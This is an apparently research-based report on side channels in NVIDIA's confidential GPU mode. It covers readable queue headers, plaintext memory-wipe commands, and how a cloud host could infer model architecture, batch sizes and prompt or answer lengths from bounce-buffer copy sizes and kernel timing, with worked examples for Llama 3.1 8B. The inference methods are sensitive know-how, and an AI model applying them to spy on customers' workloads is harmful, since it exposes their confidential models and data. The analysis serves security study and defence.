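On an ordinary GPU, the driver can read and write GPU memory directly through a window on the PCIe bus. Confidential mode closes this window, so the driver uses the GSP to move small pieces of data. The driver starts each read or write with the same type of request in the command queue, and the data travels encrypted through a bounce buffer.

The driver encrypts the request, which contains the size of the transfer. To find out whether the transfer's duration would reveal its size instead, Gu and colleagues logged all 4,394 such transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the whole life of a CVM.

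| Size of transfer | Effect on duration |
|---|---|
| 8 to 256 bytes | Little, because the fixed cost of the request dominates |
| 4,096 bytes | Clearly longer, for both reads and writes |

The durations form two separate clusters, so timing a transfer reveals about one bit of information. An observer could usually tell a full 4,096-byte page from a small transfer, but could not tell 8 bytes from 256.

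Gu and colleagues recorded the durations inside the VM, with their modified driver. A host would have to estimate them from outside by watching the queues for a request and then its reply. That seems feasible, because the positions in both queues are readable, but polling would add some error. They did not test how well separated the clusters would remain with that error.

The host may not need timing to learn the data's size. Encryption preserves length, so a host that watches the bounce buffer could probably see how many bytes change. The timing result matters more for defense, because padding the data in the buffer would not hide its size if the duration still revealed it.

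This path carries very little data. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been full pages, they would total 18 MB over the life of the VM, far too little for the weights of a large language model. The transfers serve the driver's bookkeeping, and the study does not link their number or size to the customer's model.

### How unified memory protects its commands

A program that uses unified memory doesn't have to copy its data explicitly. When the CPU or the GPU needs a page that is in the other's memory, the UVM driver moves it by sending commands to the GPU's copy engines. NVIDIA protects these commands much more thoroughly than the headers in the GSP queue.

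On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes a batch of commands into a *pushbuffer* in main memory. It puts a pointer to the batch in a circular queue, advances a counter that marks the end of the queue, and notifies the copy engine. The last command in the batch increments a *semaphore*, a number in memory that the driver checks to see whether the work has finished. The host could access all of these structures if they stayed in shared memory.

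In confidential mode, the driver first uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of channels. Each pair has a launch channel, which starts work, and a confirmation channel, which readies the launch channel for its next job. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how the driver then runs a batch of commands:

1. The driver picks a launch channel, encrypts the batch with that channel's key and puts it in the bounce buffer.
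2. It writes a short set of launch instructions for this particular batch, encrypts them too and puts them in the same shared memory.
3. Fixed commands, which SEC2 loaded into the channel during setup, decrypt the launch instructions into protected GPU memory.
4. The launch instructions decrypt the batch, set up its queue inside protected memory and start it on another copy engine.
5. The confirmation channel moves the launch channel back to its fixed commands, ready for the next batch.
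6. The copy engines encrypt the semaphores and write them to the bounce buffer, where the driver collects and decrypts them.

The host therefore can't read the commands, the memory addresses in them, the queue or the progress counters. In the GSP queue, the commands are encrypted, but the host can still read the headers and positions. This difference suggests that NVIDIA could protect the GSP queue better. Gu and colleagues attribute such gaps to parts of the driver that were written before confidential computing and that NVIDIA has to update one by one.

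Each batch puts new ciphertext in the bounce buffer, and each completed batch changes an encrypted semaphore. A host that watches both locations might be able to count batches and measure how long they take, without learning what they do. Gu and colleagues don't list this as a leak, and nobody appears to have measured it on a confidential GPU.

The confirmed leak is in the SEC2 channel. Its queue, end-of-queue counter and semaphores are in shared memory, neither signed nor encrypted. Its commands are readable but signed, and they are predefined setup commands that contain no secrets. A hostile host could point the queue at its own commands, but SEC2 checks the signatures and should refuse to run them. Because this channel mainly prepares the other channels, the host would mainly learn that a VM is setting up unified memory, and when.

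### Readable commands for wiping memory

When the driver frees GPU memory, it has to erase the contents so that the next user can't recover them. On an ordinary GPU, a copy engine does this. In confidential mode, the driver gives the job to SEC2, which can check signed commands. The driver splits a large block into chunks and signs the commands to wipe them. For each chunk, SEC2 verifies the signature, overwrites the memory with zeros and updates a semaphore. After the last chunk, SEC2 signals that the whole block is clean.

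Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs wiping commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can read them. They also found that the completion signals are unprotected, because SEC2 cannot encrypt. The host can't alter a wiping command without SEC2 detecting the change, but it could tamper with the signal that the wiping is done.

Of the lesser leaks in the study, the readable commands may be the most informative. A command to wipe memory has to include the location and amount of memory to wipe. If the host can decode these values, it can add up how much GPU memory the customer has just freed. Unloading a model could therefore reveal roughly how much memory it used.

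This is an inference from how wiping works, and Gu and colleagues did not try to estimate a model's size this way. Software that serves language models commonly reserves most of the GPU's memory at the start and divides it up internally, so the size of the freed block would reflect the reservation rather than the model. A program that frees memory after each request would leak more, especially if longer inputs need larger allocations.

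### A pointer that moves with each memory fault

A GPU memory fault occurs when a program tries to use an address it can't access, such as one in memory it has already freed. The GPU records the details in a buffer. In confidential mode, this buffer is in protected memory, which the driver can't read, so the GSP encrypts each record and copies it to one of two buffers in shared memory. One is for faults from the GPU's arithmetic units, and the other is for faults from units such as the copy engines.

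Gu and colleagues used a CUDA program to cause faults on purpose and followed the records. The contents stay encrypted, but the GSP writes the position of the latest record unencrypted to a control register that the host can also read. A host that watches this register can count the faults and note when they happen.

The researchers consider the risk low because faults are rare. This is reasonable for a program that copies its data explicitly and has no serious bugs. But unified memory handles page faults as part of its normal operation, so a program that depends on it heavily could produce many more faults, and their timing would partly follow the program's memory use. The study did not measure such a program.

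### Why CUDA has no verdict

CUDA carries the customer's computation, so it is the most important of the six paths, but the researchers can report the least about it. They wrote a small CUDA program that allocated GPU memory, copied data to the GPU and launched kernels. The program called the low-level driver functions directly so that they could control each step.

Gu and colleagues found that the CUDA driver contacts the open kernel-mode driver only when it initializes, creates channels and fetches its keys, or cleans up memory. It copies data and launches GPU work without the kernel-mode driver. They could therefore see which keys the CUDA driver fetched, but not exactly what it encrypts with them or what it writes to shared memory between these contacts.

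They identify five kinds of data that need protection on this path: the customer's data, the kernel code, the kernel arguments, the launch configuration and the command queues. Tan and colleagues' trace of a copy on the H100 supplies much of the missing detail about the customer's data. How the command queues are protected is the least certain. Gu and colleagues reason that NVIDIA must either keep them in protected GPU memory or encrypt them in the bounce buffer, as it does for unified memory. But NVIDIA left the queue of the SEC2 setup channel in plaintext, so this reasoning is not conclusive.

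If a CUDA queue had a readable counter like the one in the GSP queue, the host could count the customer's work submissions exactly. If NVIDIA protects the queues fully, the host has to infer that number from ciphertext changes and timing. Any work whose completion SEC2 signalled directly to the CUDA driver would also leave a readable trace. "Unknown" in the table means that the evidence doesn't show whether the path leaks or is safe.

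### What a host could do with the driver's activity

Gu and colleagues conclude that the remaining signals "can enable inference of computational behavior". This is plausible, but they did not carry out such an inference. They recovered no model architecture, prompt or output from the headers, and reported no experiment in which an observer tries to tell two models or two inputs apart.

The GSP headers are unlikely to reveal much about a language model that is already running. The CUDA driver mostly contacts the kernel-mode driver when a program starts and ends, so requests to the GSP should cluster at those times. In between, the server may answer thousands of prompts with little management traffic. The host can watch the customer's program start, claim resources and shut down, but a cloud provider already knows much of this because it starts the VM, assigns the GPU and carries the network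 traffic.

The headers could be more useful to an attacker if the customer's software allocates and frees GPU memory while it runs, in amounts that depend on the input. The requests to the GSP and the wiping commands would then partly depend on the input too. The headers could also help an attacker interpret other signals. An observer can no longer sort packets by content as Hermes did, but readable management headers might at least help to separate the driver's housekeeping from the customer's copies and to recognize when a program has finished loading. Neither possibility has experimental support so far.

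The integrity findings are similar. A host that can alter queue positions and completion signals has more influence than NVIDIA intended, but Gu and colleagues do not show that it could make the GPU reveal data or compute a wrong result. They propose encrypting the headers as well and making the timing constant or noisy.

### NVIDIA's response and newer drivers

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a statement about the findings. As of August 30, 2026, its public list of people who have reported security flaws included none of the eight researchers. Their absence is only weak evidence of how NVIDIA responded, since the company may have fixed a problem without crediting anyone, or decided that readable headers are a design limitation and not a flaw.

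NVIDIA updated its white paper on confidential mode in August 2025, a month after the preprint appeared. In it, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted." But in the GSP queue, the commands and results are encrypted while their headers are not, and SEC2 receives memory-wiping commands in plaintext.

An earlier version of the driver signed the wiping commands with the same key that it used for other kernel-mode commands to SEC2. Later versions have two keys reserved for wiping, one for signatures and one for encryption. In the versions Gu and colleagues examined, the driver used only the signing key. They speculate that NVIDIA may eventually encrypt the commands with the other key, which would close that leak but leave SEC2's completion signals readable.

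The tests used drivers 550 and 570, which are no longer recent. NVIDIA released a newer data center driver on August 3, 2026 (*Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, 2026), and the study's measurements can't establish whether it still leaves the headers in plaintext. Researchers could check this fairly easily, because the code that builds the headers is in the open-source part of the driver. To check CUDA, they would need NVIDIA's cooperation or a good deal of reverse engineering.

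## What the size and number of bulk copies can reveal

A customer's weights, prompts and generated text all travel over the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could not inspect. The amount of traffic depends on what the program is doing. A language model processes the tokens of a prompt (words or pieces of words) in one burst, then generates the answer one token at a time. Verma and Drean (2026) point out in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that only a few kilobytes cross PCIe for each token if the model's weights and working data already fit in GPU memory. Bulk copies happen mostly when a program loads a model or runs short of GPU memory and has to move data in and out.

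We know about these copies from performance studies run inside the VM to find out why confidential mode was slow. No arXiv preprint appears to describe an end-to-end attack that recovers a customer's model, prompts or outputs from recorded bounce-buffer traffic in NVIDIA's confidential mode. The measurements make parts of such an attack look feasible, but every claim in this section about an attack is an inference from them.

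### Estimating a copy's size from outside the VM

The host first has to find the bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues describe an easy way to find the GSP's queues. The table of queue addresses begins with its own address, so an attacker can scan memory in 4,096-byte steps for a page that starts this way. Nobody has reported a similar marker for CUDA's buffers, so the host would have to look for shared pages that change during a transfer.

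The host probably doesn't have to separate GPU copies from disk and network traffic, because the NVIDIA driver manages separate buffers for the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that on a B200, only the VM's virtual disk and network devices used SWIOTLB, Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer. Verma and Drean, however, give SWIOTLB as an example of the GPU's staging area.

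Once the host has found the buffer, it could estimate a copy's size in at least three ways. The simplest is to compare snapshots of the buffer from before and after the copy. Fresh ciphertext looks random, so each byte that the copy overwrites has a 255 in 256 chance of changing. The last changed byte is therefore almost certainly the end of the copy, and the chance that the copy's last two bytes both stay the same is only 1 in 65,536. With clean snapshots, the host could measure the length almost to the byte.

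The host could also make shared pages temporarily inaccessible, because on Intel TDX the hypervisor manages the page tables for these pages, as *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) explains. The VM's next write to such a page would cause a fault and hand control to the hypervisor, which would learn when the VM wrote to each 4,096-byte page without polling. This would slow the copy a great deal, and none of the performance studies tried it.

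The remaining method is to time the copy. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds for different sizes on one confidential B200, and dividing size by speed gives the approximate time per copy:

| Size of copy | Measured speed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 31 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1.8 ms |
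| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7.0 ms |

A 64 KB copy is 16 times as large as a 4 KB copy but takes only slightly longer, so timing is nearly useless for telling sizes apart in this range. Above about 1 MB, the time grows almost in proportion to the size. The speed depends on the machine, since the CPU does the encryption in software. Yang and colleagues reached at most 3.03 GB/s on an H100 server with its processors fixed at 2.1 GHz. This variation shouldn't hinder the host much, because it can calibrate by running its own confidential VM on the same hardware.

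The host may also learn something when the driver allocates new buffers. Yang and colleagues traced a kernel launch and saw the driver allocate a bounce buffer and convert private pages into shared ones, alongside calls to the hypervisor. If the driver does the same before some copies, the host would learn how many pages it added. A driver that reserves its buffers once and keeps them would not leak this.

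### What blurs the estimate

Large copies cross in pieces. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the VM and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, each handling about 517 KB, which matches the size of the driver's bounce buffer. If each full piece has size *c* and the host counts *n* pieces, then

(*n* − 1) × *c* < size of copy ≤ *n* × *c*

A 32 MiB copy has about 65 pieces (*n* ≈ 65), so the uncertainty in its size is one piece, or 1.5% of the total. If the host can also measure the last piece, which is usually shorter, it can determine the copy's exact size and where it ends.

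Counting pieces is hard because the driver reuses its buffers. At 10 GB/s, a new 517 KB piece could overwrite the last one about every 52 microseconds, so the host would have to check at least that often. The GSP queue has readable sequence numbers that would show whether the host had missed an entry, but nobody has found an equivalent on the CUDA path. The hypervisor controls when the VM's virtual processors run, so it could try pausing them between pieces. It could also use the copy's total time instead of a count.

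Merging arrays hides more from the host than splitting them into chunks does. If a program packs ten arrays into one block before copying it, the host can measure the block's size but has no direct way to tell where each array ends. The host can find those boundaries more easily when the program sends the arrays separately in chunks, though it still needs a short final chunk or a pause to mark each one.

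Pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, is another complication. Outside confidential mode, it speeds up copies because the GPU can fetch the data directly. In confidential mode, Yang and colleagues found that pinned and ordinary memory transferred at nearly the same speed, and that NVIDIA's profiler labeled some pinned copies as managed memory. They conclude that the driver handles pinned memory through the paging system for unified memory. If so, data may cross when the GPU requests a page rather than when the program calls the copy function, and the traffic would follow the program's arrays less closely.

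### Copies that take turns

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, studied the CPU–GPU path on two Blackwell systems, one with RTX Pro 6000 cards and one with B300s, and repeated some tests on a Hopper H200. They found that copies mostly run one at a time, which should make the traffic easier for an observer to follow.

A CUDA program works inside a *context*, which holds its memory and other resources on the GPU. Within a context, it can put work in several queues, called *streams*, so that operations in different streams overlap. Yin and Wang sent 32-byte copies from the GPU to the VM, first through one stream and then through 16:

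| System | Confidential mode | Time per copy, 1 stream | Time per copy, 16 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Off | 17 µs | 13 µs |
| Blackwell | On | 40 µs | 39 µs |
| H200 | On | 35 µs | 34 µs |

With confidential mode on, adding streams barely increased copy speed, but adding contexts helped. On the RTX Pro 6000, the combined speed of copies to the GPU rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. Copies marked as asynchronous also blocked the program until they finished.

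In a program with one context, the host should usually see copies one at a time, perhaps with pauses between them. This is an inference from timings inside the VM, and Yin and Wang note that they could not observe the copy channels directly. A program that spreads its copies over several contexts would not show this pattern.

#### The cost of a small copy

Yin and Wang put the fixed overhead of a copy to the GPU at roughly 330 microseconds. This can't apply to every small copy, because their own 32-byte copies from the GPU took 40 microseconds, and Tan and colleagues measured about 15 microseconds for 32 bytes sent to an H100.

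The high figure comes from a profile of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models:

| Type of copy in vLLM | Number of calls | Average, mode off | Average, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocates new memory, then copies to the GPU | 1,138 | 31.7 µs | 1,389 µs |
| Copies into an existing array | 2,628 | 25.1 µs | 31.0 µs |

The copies that allocated new memory became 44 times slower and accounted for nearly all of the lost time. The cause is still unclear. Yin and Wang patched vLLM to keep a permanent pinned buffer, which should have helped if the allocation itself were the cause, but performance did not improve. The duration an observer measures for a small copy may depend much more on how the software prepares the copy than on how many bytes it contains.

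#### How much throughput this costs

The effect on language-model serving varied widely on the B300:

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, requests arriving at a limited rate | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, dense | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 27.6% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Yin and Wang attribute the larger losses to the small, frequent copies that this routing adds to each step. A host that can count copies per step may be able to tell the two kinds of model apart, though nobody has tested this. The B300 figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

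Much of the loss is avoidable. By default, vLLM tries to return one step's output while it prepares the next, but in confidential mode this overlap fails and only adds overhead. Turning it off raised Qwen3.6-27B's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second with 128 concurrent requests. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of only 1% to 3% for well-configured serving on the B200.

The faster setting probably also makes the traffic easier to interpret. At each step, the server runs the model, picks the tokens, sends them back to the CPU in one small copy and waits for that copy to finish before continuing. An observer would see one such copy per step, at regular intervals.

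### How PipeLLM predicts the next transfer

Tan and colleagues built PipeLLM to speed up confidential GPUs. It guesses which block of data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance. To do so, it has to recognize different kinds of traffic without help from the application, which is close to what an attacker would want to do.

The relevant traffic comes from *swapping*. When a model and its working data don't fit in GPU memory, the software keeps part of them in the VM and moves data to and from the GPU as needed. It may swap the model's weights or its *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for tokens already processed so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

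PipeLLM uses size to recognize swaps. They are usually larger than 128 KB, while other copies, such as prompts and output tokens, are usually smaller than 8 KB. It then separates weights from KV cache by calculating in advance how large each should be for the model in use. After that, it predicts the next swap from the order of earlier ones:

| What the software swaps | Usual order of return |
|---|---|
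| Weights of layers that don't fit on the GPU | The same layers in the same order on every pass |
| KV cache, one layer at a time | First out, first back |
| KV cache, one request at a time | Last out, first back |

If the software has repeatedly loaded layers 1, 3 and 4 in that order and has just loaded layer 1 again, PipeLLM predicts that layer 3 is next and prepares it. Tan and colleagues report a prediction success rate near 100% for KV-cache swaps in vLLM, where the last data swapped out is the first swapped back in.

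This shows that the traffic is regular, but a host might not be able to predict it as well as PipeLLM does. PipeLLM runs inside the VM, where it has access to the exact size and memory addresses of every copy and to the identity of the running model. A host would have to estimate the sizes and might not know the model. Even so, a rough estimate should put most copies on the correct side of the large gap between 8 KB and 128 KB.

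Weight swapping would give an observer the most traffic to analyze. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, whose weights need about 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so at least 52 GB of weights had to stay outside the GPU and cross the bus again on each pass through the model. An observer who missed part of one pass could fill in the gap from the next, and could count the passes to estimate how many tokens the model generated. Neither has been tried on a confidential GPU.

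PipeLLM also adds side channels. When it has encrypted a block for a counter value the GPU has not yet reached, it sends 1-byte dummy copies until the counter catches up. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who observes these copies can tell that the system is swapping, and could estimate how often its predictions fail. They leave open what the attacker could do with this information.

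### Worked example: loading Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B is an openly available language model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. Suppose that a program loads it with 16-bit weights, so each weight takes 2 bytes, and copies each array to the GPU separately. The sizes follow from the model's published dimensions:

| Array | Shape | Size | Number | Pieces of about 517 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
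| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 MiB | 2 per layer | 65 |
| Attention: key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8 MiB | 2 per layer | 17 |
| Feed-forward | 14,336 × 4,096 | 112 MiB | 3 per layer | 227 |
| Normalization | 4,096 | 8 KiB | 2 per layer | 1 |
| Token embedding and final output | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,002 MiB | 2 in the model | 2,030 |

The piece counts assume that copies to the GPU use the same piece size that Asad and Grunseid measured for copies from the GPU. Each layer has 416 MiB of weights, so the 32 layers have 13,312 MiB. The two large arrays bring the total to 15,316 MiB, or about 16.1 GB.

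An observer who recovers these sizes in order can work backwards to the architecture. Hermes calculated the length of some weight blocks from layer settings it already knew, and here the attacker does the reverse:

1. **Width.** Query matrices are often square. With 2 bytes per weight, a 32 MiB square matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. With 1 or 4 bytes, the number of rows would not be a whole number, so the size also suggests the number format. The 8 KiB normalization arrays confirm the width, since they contain one 2-byte number per unit of width.
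2. **Attention layout.** An 8 MiB matrix with one side of 4,096 has another side of 1,024, a quarter of the width. This points to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head, and here the ratio is four to one. The sizes don't reveal the number of heads, because 32 heads of size 128 and 64 heads of size 64 need the same amount of space.
3. **Feed-forward width.** 112 MiB ÷ (2 × 4,096) gives 14,336.
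4. **Vocabulary.** 1,002 MiB ÷ (2 × 4,096) gives 128,256 tokens.
5. **Depth.** The pattern of a layer repeats 32 times.

The attacker would probably compare the sequence with a table of public models instead of doing the algebra. The size of the embedding could help distinguish models whose layers match. Mistral 7B has the same layer dimensions and number of layers as Llama 3.1 8B, but its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so its embedding takes 250 MiB. Llama 3 8B has the same sizes as Llama 3.1 8B throughout, so an attacker could not tell them apart by length. A customer's fine-tuned version of either would normally have those sizes too.

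#### When the loader hides the pattern

Serving programs often combine the query, key and value matrices into one array, and two of the feed-forward matrices into another. If the loader combines them before the copy, the observer sees blocks of 48 MiB and 224 MiB. This hides very little, because 48 MiB at a width of 4,096 gives 6,144 rows, which is 4,096 for the query matrix plus 1,024 each for the key and value matrices. Packing each layer into a single 416 MiB block hides more, because many combinations of widths fit the same total, but the number of blocks would still reveal the depth.

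Splitting a model across GPUs changes the sizes predictably. With two GPUs, each might receive matrices of 16, 4 and 56 MiB, half the original sizes. The small normalization arrays usually go to every GPU in full, so their size could still reveal the model's true width. If the host monitors transfers to both GPUs, it could also add the halves to get the original matrix sizes.

Parallel loading is probably a bigger obstacle. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, which takes up 59 GiB in 15 files, onto a confidential B300 with several loaders:

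| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s |
| Default with 8 threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loading library | 36.3 s |
| 8 CUDA contexts, kept open | 20.0 s |
| 8 CUDA contexts, prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

The default loader averaged only 0.2 GB/s. At the 11 GB/s that one context could sustain on this machine, the copies would take about 6 of the 287 seconds. Nothing large needs to cross the bus during the rest of that time, so the boundaries between copies could be quite clear. The fastest loader sends data through eight contexts at once and assembles the model's arrays on the GPU. The host would see eight overlapping streams, and if the loader cuts the files into blocks that don't follow the arrays, the array sizes may never appear on the bus. Yin and Wang did not study what the host sees with any of these loaders.

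The host can still see the total size of the copies. A total of 16.1 GB in 16-bit weights means about 8 billion parameters, which narrows the list of possible public models but doesn't identify the exact one. The host may not need the GPU traffic to learn this total, because it also provides the disk or network connection through which the VM reads the encrypted model files.

### Worked example: the tokens that come back

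While a model is serving requests, its weights stay in GPU memory and the copies are small. A server groups the active requests into a batch and generates one token per request at each step. The GPU then returns the tokens' ID numbers to the VM, which turns them into text.

Yin and Wang report about 512 bytes of sampled tokens per step in vLLM with 128 requests at once. This works out at 4 bytes per ID, the size of a 32-bit integer. If every active request adds one ID, then

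batch size = bytes returned ÷ 4

after the observer subtracts any fixed overhead, such as the authentication tag. The IDs themselves stay encrypted, and every ID has the same length, so this doesn't reveal which token the model picked.

The formula depends on the server's software. If a version used 8-byte IDs, an attacker who assumed 4-byte IDs would estimate twice the real batch size. Some servers also pad a batch to a standard size, such as by treating 5 requests as 8. The 512-byte figure does not show whether vLLM pads the tokens it returns, because 128 is a likely standard size. An attacker could test this by running the same version of vLLM and varying the number of requests.

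With one active request, counting the steps gives the length of the answer: 300 readbacks mean 300 tokens. With several requests, the observer has to work from changes in the batch. Suppose that the host sees this:

| Steps | Bytes returned per step | Active requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 12 | 3 |
| 41–90 | 16 | 4 |
| 91–200 | 12 | 3 |

A fourth request joined at step 41, and one request finished after step 90. The finished answer had 50 tokens if it belonged to the fourth request, and at least 90 if it belonged to one of the original three. The host can't tell which from the copy sizes alone, and if one request ends just as another begins, the size doesn't change. The host could distinguish these cases more reliably by matching size changes with the arrival of encrypted requests and responses on the VM's network connection, which it also carries.

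The slow pace of generation makes this signal easier to catch than the pieces of a model load. In the run with overlapping turned off, each step took about 27 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than a 517 KB piece stays in the buffer at full speed. Even a host that checked the buffer only once per millisecond could check it about 27 times per step. It is less certain that the host could learn which change belongs to the returned tokens, because vLLM also made six small copies to the GPU in each step, and encrypted commands and completion signals cross as well.

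Steps and tokens don't always match one to one. With speculative decoding, a server drafts several tokens and checks them together, so one step can add more than one token to the answer. A server could also collect tokens from several steps and return them in one copy.

The size of a copy can also be used to estimate a prompt's length. The server sends the prompt's token IDs to the GPU, so at 4 bytes each, a 2,000-token prompt would need 8,000 bytes. The estimate would be too high if the server sent other data in the same copy or combined several prompts.

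Nobody has shown that the host of a confidential GPU can recover batch sizes, prompt lengths or output lengths from the size and number of bulk copies. The closest evidence is from Song and colleagues, who worked outside confidential mode and inferred output length from how long a neighbor's traffic lasted.

### Worked example: moving the KV cache

The KV cache is much larger than the tokens it represents. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value for each key-value head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so in 16-bit numbers a token needs

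2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

If the server moves a whole request's cache, the observer can divide the transfer's size by 128 KiB to get the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer so far. A 1 GiB transfer corresponds to 8,192 tokens. Servers usually divide the cache into blocks. With 16 tokens per block, the size goes up in steps of 2 MiB, so the observer learns the length only to within 16 tokens. If the server copies each layer's share of a block separately, each copy is only 64 KiB. Timing gives a poor estimate of the size of such small copies, so the observer would have to count them.

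We can apply this to one real transfer. Yin and Wang restored 1.1 GiB of KV cache per request for Qwen2.5-3B on a confidential B300. The model's published dimensions imply 36 KiB per token, so 1.1 GiB corresponds to about 32,000 tokens, close to the model's limit of 32,768. Yin and Wang were studying delays, and the size comes from inside the VM, but their measurement shows that transfers large enough to time accurately do occur on confidential hardware.

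Tan and colleagues found that vLLM rarely swapped the KV cache between GPU and CPU memory at low request rates, but swapped much more as requests increased. The host could therefore infer from the start of swapping that the GPU is short of memory. An observer who watched only a lightly loaded server might never see a KV cache transfer.

When a request's cache returns, the host can't recognize it by its ciphertext, because the IV has changed. The host could try to match sizes instead, and because vLLM brings back the most recently removed cache first, it would often know which one to expect. Tan and colleagues considered resending the old ciphertext to avoid encrypting the cache again, but noted that attackers could then recognize repeated data and might be able to replay it.

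Some servers also save the cache of finished requests, in case a later request starts with the same text. A restore could reveal that a new prompt repeats part of an old one, and roughly how many tokens they share. In one test, Yin and Wang configured vLLM to save only blocks that had appeared at least twice, and the data leaving the GPU fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. The host's operator would have far less traffic to study, but if they knew the rule, each save would reveal that the customer had processed the same text before.

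Some operators process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, which means the KV cache must move between them for every request, even when there is plenty of memory. The network card can normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the bounce buffers on both machines. They did not measure such a system, but if it sends each request's cache separately, the host could estimate each prompt's length from the size of a single transfer.

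## Kernel launches and their timing

A language model that fits in GPU memory requires few large CPU–GPU transfers while generating an answer, but the CPU still sends the GPU commands to run kernels, often thousands of times per answer. These commands are short and, on a confidential GPU, probably encrypted, so an observer learns little from their size or content. Their timing may reveal more, because a kernel with more work usually runs longer.

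Three published attacks use this kind of timing to infer information about a model or its input. All three ran without confidential mode, and only one gave the attacker control of the host. How far they apply to an H100 depends on which parts of a launch are visible from outside the GPU.

### How a launch reaches the GPU

Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced kernel launches on an A40, an NVIDIA data center card from the generation before the H100, in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. They modified the open kernel-mode driver to pause the program each time it submitted work, then read the commands the closed CUDA driver had just written. An ordinary launch uses the same structures as unified memory: a pushbuffer for the commands, a circular queue that points to them, and a semaphore that the last command updates. After adding an entry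 to the queue, the driver writes the channel's number to the *doorbell*, a GPU register that alerts the GPU to new work. The GPU then reads the entry, fetches the commands and passes them to the units that run kernels.

On this machine the pushbuffer was in main memory and the queue was in GPU memory. The queue entry and the doorbell value therefore crossed PCIe as small writes, and the GPU then read the commands across PCIe. A bus analyzer would record these transfers. Host software would have to look for this activity, because the program writes to the doorbell directly, without calling the operating system. Yan and colleagues decided against polling memory for new commands because polling would have missed some submissions and caught others half-written, and a host that polls has the same problem.

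Small copies can also look like launches. When a program copied less than 24 KiB to the A40, the driver put the data in the pushbuffer along with the commands instead of using a copy engine. If the driver does something similar in confidential mode, an observer could mistake a short prompt for a group of commands.

A launch call normally returns before the kernel runs, so a program can submit dozens of kernels while the GPU is still busy with the first. The spacing of the submissions then shows how fast the CPU prepares work, not how long the kernels take. The semaphore may not show when each kernel ends either, because the driver puts it at the end of a command sequence that may contain many kernels. An observer outside the GPU can time individual kernels accurately mainly when the program waits for each one to finish before launching the next.

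### Why launches follow a model's layers

Different types of layer use different kernels, which is how Hermes recognized them. In a language model, nearly all layers have the same structure, so the sequence of launches repeats. If a model has 32 layers and each needs ten kernels, one pass takes 320 launches plus a few at the start and end. An observer who could see individual launches could count the repetitions to find the number of layers, and compare the pattern within one repetition with profiles of known models.

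The durations also depend on the shape of the data. Suppose that a kernel multiplies the data for *T* tokens by a matrix of *n* × *m* weights, each stored in 2 bytes. The GPU has to do about 2*Tnm* arithmetic operations and read 2*nm* bytes of weights. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two roughly sets the duration:

time ≈ max(2*Tnm* ÷ *F*, 2*nm* ÷ *B*)

Here *F* is the number of operations per second and *B* the number of bytes the GPU can read per second. Yin and Wang measured about 1,570 trillion operations and 2,879 GB per second on a confidential B300. At those speeds, one of the 4,096 × 14,336 feed-forward matrices in Llama 3.1 8B would take:

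| Tokens processed together | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 µs |
| 128 | 41 µs |
| 2,000 | 150 µs |
| 4,000 | 299 µs |

The two terms are equal at about 545 tokens. Below that, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights, so adding tokens barely increases the kernel's duration. From this duration, an attacker could therefore estimate the length of a long prompt quite well, but could hardly tell a batch of 8 generated tokens from a batch of 128. Attention kernels, by contrast, also read the KV cache, so they take longer as a conversation grows. Real kernels don't reach these ideal speeds, and libraries choose different kernels for different shapes, so an attacker would measure durations on a test machine instead of calculating them.

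### What a CUDA graph hides

Launching kernels one at a time wastes CPU time when the same sequence runs again and again. A *CUDA graph* is a recorded sequence of kernels and copies that a program can submit with a single call. Yan and colleagues timed graphs of 1 to 2,000 short, identical kernels under an old and a new version of CUDA:

| | CUDA 11.8 | CUDA 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU time to launch 1 kernel | 1.8 µs | 1.9 µs |
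| CPU time to launch 2,000 kernels | 209 µs | 5.9 µs |
| Commands for 1 kernel | 328 bytes | 340 bytes |
| Commands for 2,000 kernels | 45,476 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Doorbell writes | More for longer graphs | Always 1 |

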